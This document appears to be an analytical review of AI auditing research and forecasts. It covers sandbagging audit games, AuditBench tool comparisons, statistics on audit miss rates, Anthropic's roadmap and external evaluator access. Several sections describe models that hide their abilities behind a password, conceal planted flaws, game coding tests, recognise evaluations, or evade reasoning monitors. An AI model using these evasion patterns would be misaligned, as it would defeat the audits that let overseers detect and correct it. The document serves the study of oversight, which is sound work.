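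The UK AI Security Institute and its partners set a much harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). They studied models that sandbag, or conceal their abilities, which would undermine any test for dangerous capabilities. A red team prepared five models. Two scored below their true ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were decoys that did not sandbag, some with distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three decoys. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 they would get on average by tossing a coin for each model.

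Reading transcripts failed to identify the sandbaggers because the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model's answers. Training a sandbagger on a single correct demonstration of the task always restored its full performance. Honest models sometimes improved too, which made this a poor way to identify sandbaggers, but a developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to identify them.

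### Which tools help

*AuditBench* lets researchers compare tools across 14 flawed behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model, and can chat with it and use one extra tool. The agent succeeds if any of its ten final guesses describes the behaviour, which is a generous standard.

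| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | The target continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | The auditor chooses the first words of the target's answer | 51.6% |
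| The same three tools, without a helper | | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Supplies summaries and transcripts of 50 earlier conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Pushes the target's activations towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools take the target out of its usual role or interfere with how it begins an answer, because training a model not to confess mostly affects what it writes as an assistant. One set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, which chat alone rarely exposed. When the agent had such a model write the user's side of a conversation, the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. This prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how researchers had trained the model to behave this way.

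The helper model matters because agents use tools badly. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had text completion but no helper, it never tried text completion. The helper writes many varied prompts and returns all the results at once.

Interpretability tools gave mixed results. On the easiest group of models, adding one raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In that group, sparse autoencoders helped the agent detect one model's scepticism about AI regulation. It found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder's features, but in 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools. In another case, the features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong hint that the model was cheating on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

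*AuditBench* uses the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool surfaces the right evidence but the agent doesn't reach the right conclusion. Some tools made the agent perform worse. Agents with the Petri material questioned the target about a third as often as agents without it. They were better at noticing a model that gave in to mistaken users, succeeding in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17 for agents without the material. They were worse at noticing a model that withheld information to protect animals, with 37 successes compared with 60. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions.

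In Anthropic's 2025 game, by contrast, interpretability and searching the training data were key to the agents' success. The two results are compatible, since *AuditBench* covers different flaws and gives its agent no training data to search. They suggest that a ranking of tools based on one set of test models can't be relied on for another.

Results for the hardest group of models in *AuditBench* show the same thing. These models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and their concealment training explicitly penalised confessions. The tools' average success rate was 22.2%, against 51.3% for the easiest group. Nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Someone who had tested only on the easiest models would have thought several of these tools were nearly ready. The agent's limits may explain part of this, since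 Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026. Stronger agents may already make better use of the same tools.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose an audit method misses a fraction *p* of flaws. The chance that it misses none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate of *p* with 95% confidence, this chance has to be 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

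The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. If *n* trials produce no misses, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is under 1% takes about 300 trials, and under 0.1% takes about 3,000. If there is one miss, the first figure rises to about 470.

The existing tests are tiny by this standard. The audit of the saboteurs caught all three, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 63%. The games described above supply only about 120 flawed models, even counting the smaller copies of *AuditBench*'s 56 models, and nearly all of their behaviours come from the same set of 14. *Pando* has 720 models, but they are small and follow arbitrary rules.

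Models that share a behaviour are not independent trials, so each adds less evidence than an independent model would. With four models per behaviour and a correlation ρ between their results, 56 models are equivalent to about 56/(1 + 3ρ) independent ones. At an assumed ρ of 0.5 that is 22, so a perfect score would put the miss rate below about 13%. At ρ = 1 it is 14, one per behaviour, and the bound rises to about 20%. Rerunning the agent on the same model, as *AuditBench* does 16 times for each tool, measures how consistent the agent is but doesn't test it on new flaws.

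An auditor also has to recognize models without hidden flaws, because simply flagging every model would catch all the flawed ones. Suppose that 1 model in 50 has a hidden flaw, and that an auditor catches 90% of the flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 98, so only about one flag in six would be correct. Showing that the false-alarm rate is under 1% takes another 300 trials on clean models. The decoys in the sandbagging game show how hard it can be to avoid false alarms.

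For now, weak tools rather than too few test models keep auditors from reaching a 1% miss rate. The best tool in *AuditBench* still misses 42% of the time, and a few dozen models are enough to establish that. The number of test models will become the constraint once the tools are much better, but a well-funded team could make hundreds in parallel. Each *AuditBench* behaviour took 6,000 training conversations or 40,000 generated documents and a small add-on to the weights of an existing model. Thinking up 300 flaws that differ in ways that matter is harder. Companies also have to give the work priority. Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that it had tested its safety arguments with planted-flaw models, but less extensively than it had intended.

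### Planted flaws and natural ones

The 3/*n* rule applies only to flaws like those in the sample. If natural flaws are different, 3,000 successes on planted ones would be weak evidence of how well audits catch natural ones, and it isn't clear whether the success rate on planted flaws would be too high or too low an estimate.

Planted flaws could well be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own. Training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, fairly readable part of a model's internals, while a flaw that emerges over the whole of training might be spread much more widely. Models that learned a behaviour from documents describing it also admit to it more readily. In the sabotage audit, the sabotaging models also misbehaved in some unrelated coding work, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

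Other features of these tests made the auditors' job harder. The red team in the sandbagging game trained its models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing, where a monitor might have noticed. Taylor and colleagues think this is more like what a malicious developer would do than what would happen by accident in training. A model that worked out its own strategy might be easier to catch, because it would leave evidence of its reasoning, or harder, because it could adapt to the auditor. In the sabotage audit, the supposedly benign models misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic sells. Treutlein and colleagues say that if the auditors had compared against better-behaved models, the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three sabotaging models.

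Audits have found behaviour that nobody planted. One of Anthropic's auditing agents found that Claude 4 tends to drift into a state of "spiritual bliss", which the company then described in the model's system card. Such findings show that the methods work on natural behaviour at least some of the time, but researchers can't calculate a miss rate from them because nobody knows how many natural oddities went unnoticed.

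### When models recognise the test

An audit tool can become less reliable without anyone changing it. If a new model detects tests more often than the last one and behaves differently when it does, the same scenarios give auditors less information about how it behaves outside tests.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) largely aims to make tests harder for models to recognize. Its developers rewrote the seed instructions with more concrete detail and added a classifier that checks each message from the auditor and triggers a rewrite if the message looks implausible. On Claude models, the new instructions alone reduced recognition by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a model that had mentioned being tested in 30% of conversations would still do so in about 16%.

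The figures include only cases where a model wrote down its suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic expected unspoken recognition to fall as well but had no concrete evidence of how much, and work on natural language autoencoders has since found that models often recognise tests without mentioning it. Some clues also can't be removed, because a test of whether a model abuses its authority has to give it authority, which is unusual.

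Making the tests more realistic also made the scores harder to interpret. The developers made temptations less obvious by placing them later in the conversation and surrounding them with routine material. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they never detected the opportunity. A lower score could therefore mean that the model was better or that the test was more subtle.

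Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. According to *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, Google's Gemini behaves more ethically when it interprets the situation as a test of its conduct, and less ethically when it interprets it as a puzzle or a role in a simulation without real consequences. Auditors therefore can't treat each score as an upper limit on good behaviour, or correct for recognition by subtracting a fixed amount.

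The problem affects more than one company. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety report, the blogger thezvi lists much higher test recognition among the main findings about the model and says it is unclear how much this affects the results. Dish, an add-on to the third version of Petri, runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software that the model would have in real use. This removes many artificial clues that the model is being tested, but developers will probably have to keep making such improvements as long as models keep getting better at spotting the remaining ones.

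### How training can blind a monitor

Developers can also make a model harder to audit by how they train it. Much auditing relies on the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which may mention that it is taking a shortcut, such as gaming a test instead of solving the problem. If training penalises the model whenever a monitor spots such a remark, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them. The monitor raises fewer alarms in either case.

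If the model still takes shortcuts but has stopped writing about them, the same monitor is now much less sensitive, and its readings don't show the change. Any error rate researchers measured earlier no longer applies. An outside auditor with access only to the finished model might not know there was anything to look for.

In its safety report for Argon, Google writes that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, so that the model's written reasoning stays useful for monitoring. It also urges the rest of the industry to keep reasoning transparent. However, thezvi notes that while Argon's reasoning is readable by default, the model can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive to, although this hurts its performance on hard tasks.

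### What behaviour alone can establish

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests, however good they become, cannot support the claims of absence that now rest on them, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides its objective whenever someone tests it will produce the same record as a model that never had one. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such tests are enough for some other purposes, like showing that a model has a certain ability or measuring its bias.

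Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the quality of the concealment. The odds that a model has a hidden flaw, after a set of clean tests, are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

P(clean tests | flaw) / P(clean tests | no flaw)

If a flawed model conceals its flaw perfectly, the ratio is 1, and even ten thousand clean tests don't change the odds. If it instead fails a fraction *q* of tests, and a sound model never fails, the ratio after *n* clean tests is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 1%, 300 clean tests reduce the odds to about a twentieth of their original value. So the argument is decisive when concealment is perfect but much weaker when a flawed model sometimes fails. However, behavioural tests can't determine *q* for a model that has so far passed all of them.

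Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add evidence from inside the model. An outside verifier would reproduce three results on secure hardware: a probe for the property in question, an experiment that switches off the components responsible for it, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. In support, they cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Such figures call for caution because a probe in the sandbagging game correctly flagged a sandbagger but also gave false alarms on the decoys' double negatives, and the auditors did not know how far to trust it.

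They consider this kind of fragility the strongest objection to their proposal. To address it, they would require several independent lines of evidence to agree. If that turns out not to be reproducible, they would have governments ask developers for narrower claims.

I think the best reply to their main argument is that many decisions can be made without claiming that a model has no hidden goals. In an approach called AI control, a developer assumes that the model may have such goals and designs its permissions and monitoring so that it could do little damage even then. A red team can test these safeguards by having a model try its hardest to break them, which only requires observing its behaviour. Similarly, a single demonstration can restore a sandbagging model's performance without settling whether the model was hiding the ability.

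Seth and Sankarapu answer that control limits the risk only while the protocol works, and that laws often concern the model itself. The first point is serious because control usually depends on monitors, which can lose their sensitivity without anyone noticing. The second is as much a reason to rewrite the laws as to distrust the tests. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if, over the next two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

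## Forecasts for interpretability and auditing, and how they have fared

Forecasts for AI safety tools have fared best when a quick test could show whether the tool worked. Anthropic finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards almost three months early, but it retired a goal that included interpretability before finishing all the work. OpenAI disbanded the team behind its four-year alignment plan after ten months. The most ambitious forecasts are for 2027 or later, so they can't be scored yet.

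### Amodei's two dates

In April 2025 Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability, on its current path, would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). He called this an "MRI for AI".

The other date was a company goal. Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A company may set a goal like this to direct its effort, even if it thinks it could well miss. The goal is also easier to achieve than the MRI. A tool that found 60 of every 100 flaws would detect most of them, but it would be a poor MRI if the 40 it missed included deception. On the ladder of maturity, the 2027 goal needs the third rung, a measured detection rate. The MRI also needs the fourth, because it has to work on very advanced models, which may hide something.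 Someone could therefore consistently expect Anthropic to meet its goal in 2027 and the MRI to arrive in 2032.

Amodei based his forecast mainly on the speed of recent progress. By April 2025, researchers could trace a model's reasoning and identify millions of concepts inside it, neither of which they could do a year earlier. He also cited an early test in which several teams found a flaw planted in a model, some of them making good use of interpretability. This is decent evidence that new methods will keep arriving, as they have, but much weaker evidence about how soon anyone will know their error rates.

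The 2027 goal may well be missed. Even on the easiest models in *AuditBench*, agents with an interpretability tool succeeded in fewer than half of their runs. Stronger agents may already have passed 50%, but reliable detection requires more than that. In February 2026 Anthropic set a more modest target, to use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", and was only moderately confident of doing so by October. If it had expected to detect most problems reliably by the end of 2027, it would probably have been more confident about this smaller step.

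Amodei himself feared that even five years would be too long, since he thought extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

### Dates for company audits

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues attached a readiness date to each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), along with rough costs.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could catch | What they could still miss | Ready | Cost |
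|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; ordinary use of several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any intentional concealment | Now | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; deeper access to systems, samples of training logs, computing records, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, gaps between policy and practice | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
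| AAL-3, high | Several years; the internals of every model, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major hidden training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

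The dates for the top two levels apply only if significant investment begins soon. The AAL-2 date also depends on auditors and companies investing in ways to protect trade secrets and agreeing on standard methods. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost figures as very uncertain. They don't derive the dates from a model or the history of similar projects, so the dates are best read as informed guesses by people who work on the problem.

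They are more specific about the obstacles. Auditors at the upper levels must be confident that nobody has left out anything important, and what is left out can be as small as a USB stick on which an employee carries a model's weights out of a data centre. The information auditors need most is also often what the company most wants to protect. Findings go out of date quickly too, so auditors have to keep monitoring.

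Each obstacle has a fairly simple remedy and a more technical one. For instance, a company could pay bounties to whistleblowers or use "proof-of-training" methods to account for its computing power. To protect secrets, it could vet the auditors and divide the sensitive material among them, or use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. The technical remedies are less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that keeps both the model and the auditor's tests private, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. AAL-4 also depends on verification hardware, for which there are separate forecasts.

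"Ready" here means that auditors could start an AAL-3 audit. Such an audit takes several years by definition, and more money can't shorten it, so one that began in early 2027 could hardly produce a full record before 2029.

### What other researchers expect

AI researchers in general were less hopeful than Amodei. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked, among other things, whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the system would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way people could understand.

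About 26% of respondents answered "very unlikely" (below 10%) and 35% answered "unlikely" (10% to 40%). 20% thought the odds were about even, 15% chose "likely" and 5% chose "very likely". Taking the middle of each range gives an average probability of about 36%.

The median answer in the same survey was an even chance that, in 2043, at least some state-of-the-art systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. That was only one category higher than the median answer for 2028, despite the fifteen extra years and the easier target of "some" systems instead of "typical" ones.

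These answers show that most researchers were doubtful in 2023, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The wording of the questions also affected the answers a great deal. When asked about machines outperforming people at every task, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put a 50% chance 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. The combined forecast for that milestone also moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

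The question about 2028 also differs from Amodei's bet because the "MRI" he describes is a tool for specialists. It could work well even on a model that explains itself badly to its users.

Some sceptics give no date. Nanda's doubts about current lines of research imply that the strongest kind of "MRI" for AI needs a new approach as well as more time. He and Amodei disagree partly because they had different targets in mind. Nanda was considering near-certain protection against superintelligence, while Amodei wanted a high probability of finding many kinds of problem. A tool that caught 90% of serious flaws in 2033 would arguably be consistent with both views.

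### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would try to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. It formed a superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a very large scale. The team would check this system partly with automated interpretability, and would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. Its goal included convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved.

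The deadline is July 2027, so the target is technically still open. But both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, moving its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote at the time that the team had struggled to get computing power.

OpenAI still does alignment research, and the technical forecast never had a proper test. The forecast assumed that a dedicated team would work on the problem for four years with a guaranteed share of resources, and that assumption failed. Long forecasts depend heavily on assumptions like this. If a company has a one-in-five chance each year of dropping a project, the project has about a 41% chance of lasting four years, however good its technical plan is.

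### Two hundred open problems

In December 2022 Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in interpretability. A small prediction market, Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), resolved at 14%.

The market counted a problem as soon as a public table listed any existing work on it, whether or not that work solved it. The table covered 12 of the 200 problems when the market opened on 20 July 2023 and 29 at the start of 2025. That is 14.5%, which the market's creator rounded down. The table gained 17 problems in a little over 17 months, and at that pace it would take more than 14 years to cover the other 171.

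The count could overstate progress, since a problem with some work on it may be nowhere near solved, or understate it, since it leaves out any work that nobody added to the table. Sparse autoencoders recovered readable features from a small language model ten months after Nanda published the list, and they probably drew effort away from it. The market price is also of little use as a forecast, because so few people took part that the most successful trader made 24 units of play money. The episode mainly shows that a list of research questions can quickly stop being a good measure of a field that changes its methods every year.

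### Has moderate assurance arrived?

AAL-2 is the first new level that Brundage and colleagues expected, so it offers the first real test of their dates.

Outside evaluators had limited access at first. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since then. Later, for a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Some parts of AAL-2 therefore existed before anyone forecast it, but they were not normal practice. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators often had little time and limited access to models and information.

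The forecast period began with a broader pilot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning. The assessment window was only four weeks, while AAL-2 takes months. METR now lists five companies that have joined such pilots, including Amazon. So by mid-2026 several companies had allowed assessments deeper than AAL-1, but none had clearly reached the full AAL-2.

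It came closer when METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. The review covered only how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the speed came from AI. METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. An outside check with this much access can evidently reach conclusions that embarrass the company. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration.

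Outsiders can't check METR's work in the same way, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this limitation in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the details would give other companies a guide to going faster. Redaction doesn't disqualify an audit under the AAL scheme, in which the public may see only a summary while the board and sometimes regulators see everything, but it does require the public to trust the auditor.

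Separately, Anthropic began embedding outside evaluators in the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

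Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access. Those in the first, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Only METR is in the third, which adds access like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

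This meets much of AAL-2. It goes further in one respect, because Brundage and colleagues list embedded auditors as one way to provide the continuous monitoring that the top two levels require. It is less clear whether it meets the other requirements of AAL-2. Auditors at that level should rerun a sample of the company's tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, and be accredited and independent. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, and the companies still choose who reviews them.

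The team's small size is another limitation. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. He argues that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that their findings should be treated as those of a pilot. Others quoted in the article were enthusiastic. Krell seems right about an audit of the whole company, but METR's work on acceleration suggests that six people can examine one question thoroughly.

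The AAL-2 forecast was a few months early for one company and more than that for the industry. In mid-October OpenAI had not yet presented a plan for embedded evaluators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Brundage and colleagues were right about the main obstacle, having made their date conditional on better protection for trade secrets, which were what the companies and evaluators argued about. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

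AAL-3 now looks unlikely by early 2027. It requires auditors to have white-box access to every model and freedom to examine any system or decision, but even METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models. Cost isn't the obstacle, since six embedded researchers at an assumed $400,000 each per year would cost $2.4 million, which is already in the range that Brundage and colleagues gave for the higher levels.

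### Anthropic's Roadmap, goal by goal

The best record of short-range forecasts comes from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals that began in February 2026. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives the earlier wording of each goal the company has finished, changed or dropped. Seven dated targets have an outcome so far.

| Goal | First target date | Stated confidence | Outcome |
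|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Done by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | Done on 29 March |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None given | Done by 8 July |
| Complete the first phase of an extreme-security research environment | 15 May 2026 | None given | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
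| Build a prototype that ties a model's outputs to its weights | 30 September 2026 | None given | Achieved, under a new name |
| Uphold Claude's constitution, including through alignment audits | 1 October 2026 | Moderate, but high for the audits apart from interpretability | Retired on 19 October |
| Automate the search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Done on 6 October 2026 |

The last of these was the clearest success. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, or ways around the classifiers. The goal was an internal method that matched or exceeded everything these outsiders could do together. Anthropic then ran its automated system on the same eight questions it had given the outsiders, against three generations of its classifiers. The system beat the best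 human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human competitions took weeks or months.

The result is impressive but a little narrower than the original goal, since the test used only biological classifiers and the goal also covered chemical weapons. The system beat the best human entry each time, but all the participants together may still have found a wider variety of jailbreaks. The 24 combinations also involve only eight questions. If each question counts as one independent trial, eight successes out of eight show with 95% confidence only that the system would match people on at least 69% of similar questions.

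The security project slipped for a different reason, a change of priorities rather than a technical failure. In April Anthropic planned to finish an inventory of what an isolated, heavily guarded research environment would need, with a first estimate of costs and timelines, by 15 May. On 5 May it moved the date to 30 September to put people on more general security improvements, turning a six-week task into a six-month one. The new date was still within the six months that Anthropic had originally allowed for such projects to produce a working answer.

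In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and planned to run models in isolated systems soon, although it had done little work on the physical security the plan included.

The prototype that ties outputs to weights matters most for auditing. Anthropic worried that attackers might alter a model after training, so it wanted a way to show that a given output came from a given set of weights. It first called this "provable inference" and now calls it "inference verification". The prototype runs on the systems that serve its models, and the company also added signatures to all its internal token traffic. This has already caught one rare, harmless fault.

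An auditor could use a similar tool to confirm that the model being audited is the one customers get. The tool has reached the second rung of the ladder, since it works on frontier models in real use. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the tool misses substitutions or raises false alarms, and the company runs the check itself. The change of name also loosens the target. Anthropic says it made the change because a company can reach high assurance in several ways and "provable" suggests too narrow an approach. That is reasonable for internal security, but an outsider who doesn't trust the company has a greater need for proof.

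For its alignment goal, Anthropic kept its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, public and up to date. It set up a process to check samples of training data against the constitution. The checks found nothing that other reviews had missed, and Anthropic stopped running them routinely. It included interpretability in all its recent system cards. It also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less thoroughly than it had planned, even though it had expressed high confidence in this part of the goal.

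The interpretability part was meant to provide a signal that behavioural tests alone would not. Nobody can say firmly whether it succeeded, because Anthropic never said how much extra signal would be enough. The closing statement makes only the weaker claim that interpretability is an important part of the assessment and features in the system cards. The system cards do contain some evidence of extra signal, such as the signs of unspoken test awareness.

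### Why some goals were easier to meet

The first three goals in the table were to make decisions and write documents, which a company can nearly always do if it wants to. The contrast between automated red-teaming and the alignment goal is more interesting, because both were research problems and Anthropic had only moderate confidence in at least part of each.

A jailbreak either gets a dangerous answer past the classifier or it doesn't, so the red-teaming system could try an attack, check the result and try again many times a day. It also had a human score to beat. The alignment team lacked ground truth, so it had no comparable way to tell whether it was succeeding. The same problem slows interpretability research and makes progress harder to forecast.

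On this view, forecasts are more trustworthy for tools that have a quick, objective test. Automated red-teaming and inference verification mainly belong in this group, but Amodei's MRI does not. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes mostly from one company over eight months.

Audits and long research programmes have also depended on what organisations were willing to do, and better technology would not have removed that dependence. AAL-2 had to wait for companies and evaluators to agree on access and publication, and the superalignment programme ended when its team disbanded.

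### How far to trust the record

Anthropic reports completing six of the seven goals. Even if it graded them all fairly, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 42% to nearly 100%. Anthropic also chose the goals, and at least two were easy.

A stricter grader could lower the score from six to two without disputing any of the facts. Only the choice of security projects and the data retention report clearly met their original terms by their first dates, give or take a day. The policy proposals may have been a week late. The isolated environment was late and incomplete, the verification prototype had a looser name by the end, and the red-teaming test was narrower than the goal. Most of these are small points, and I would still count the prototype and the red-teaming system as successes.

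Targets also changed while the work was under way. Anthropic first promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal update. In July it changed this to 90 days from the deployment of a model trained on the new version, so the 90 days start later. It described the change as a clarification. The Roadmap also gave the wrong date for the isolated environment for a time. The Anthropic page from May lists 15 September, which the company corrected to 30 September in late July.

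Withdrawing a goal can distort the record more than moving its date. The alignment goal was due on 1 October. Anthropic withdrew it on 19 October without a dated replacement, saying it wanted to think about which goals help most with alignment. In the same version of the Roadmap, Anthropic still expects to have systematic alignment audits in place by the time its AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027. That expectation no longer has a deadline that anyone could hold the company to.

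Anthropic said from the start that it could change the Roadmap, though it promised to try not to weaken goals just because it couldn't carry them out. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the policy behind the Roadmap as a plan of action, not a set of commitments, and that reading seems right. In Anthropic's favour, it publishes the old wording beside the new, admits some shortfalls and dates its changes. Outsiders could not have compiled the criticisms above without this information.

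METR's reviews give some indication of how generously Anthropic assesses itself. Besides criticising the February and August risk reports, METR (2026) doubted, in a review of the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised the tests and the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour that was found in other ways. In all three cases METR's judgement was less favourable than Anthropic's, which is a reason to discount Anthropic's own grades somewhat.

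None of those reviews covered the Roadmap. METR could publish a review of it under its new terms, which cover Anthropic's safety practices as well as its models. An outside grade would be most informative for goals like the retired one, because their results depend on judgement and the company has the most freedom to decide what counts as success.

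## Estimates for hardware and treaty verification

If rival states signed an agreement on AI, inspectors could start counting the chips in declared data centres within months. Devices that show what those chips are running would probably be ready two to five years after a serious effort began. In late 2026, most were still being designed or tested in laboratories. Methods for checking where chips are located are the most developed, largely because the US government wants to stop chip smuggling and the chip designer Nvidia already has software that does part of this checking.

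### What one state would need to know about another

Suppose the United States and China agree not to train models above a certain size, and to test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them widely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides the checking into four tasks. The first two are to confirm that a state's declared models and their outputs were produced as it says, and that the models have the required properties, such as a low score on a weapons test. The other two are to look for undeclared work in known data centres, and for undeclared data centres.

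The verifier has to find out where the AI chips are, what they are running, and whether the model that passed the tests is the one in use. Company auditors face some of the same questions, but a state can do far more than a company to mislead a verifier. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume an opponent that physically possesses the chips and may spend billions of dollars on cheating. They want mechanisms that make cheating vastly more expensive, for example by making a banned training run take over 100 times as long.

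### How the mechanisms work

Inspection is the simplest method. States register their data centres and chips, and inspectors visit, check a random sample and install cameras so that nobody can move chips unnoticed. Nuclear treaties are a precedent for this kind of monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as "currently deployable", although it takes a lot of labour and visits alone can't provide continuous monitoring.

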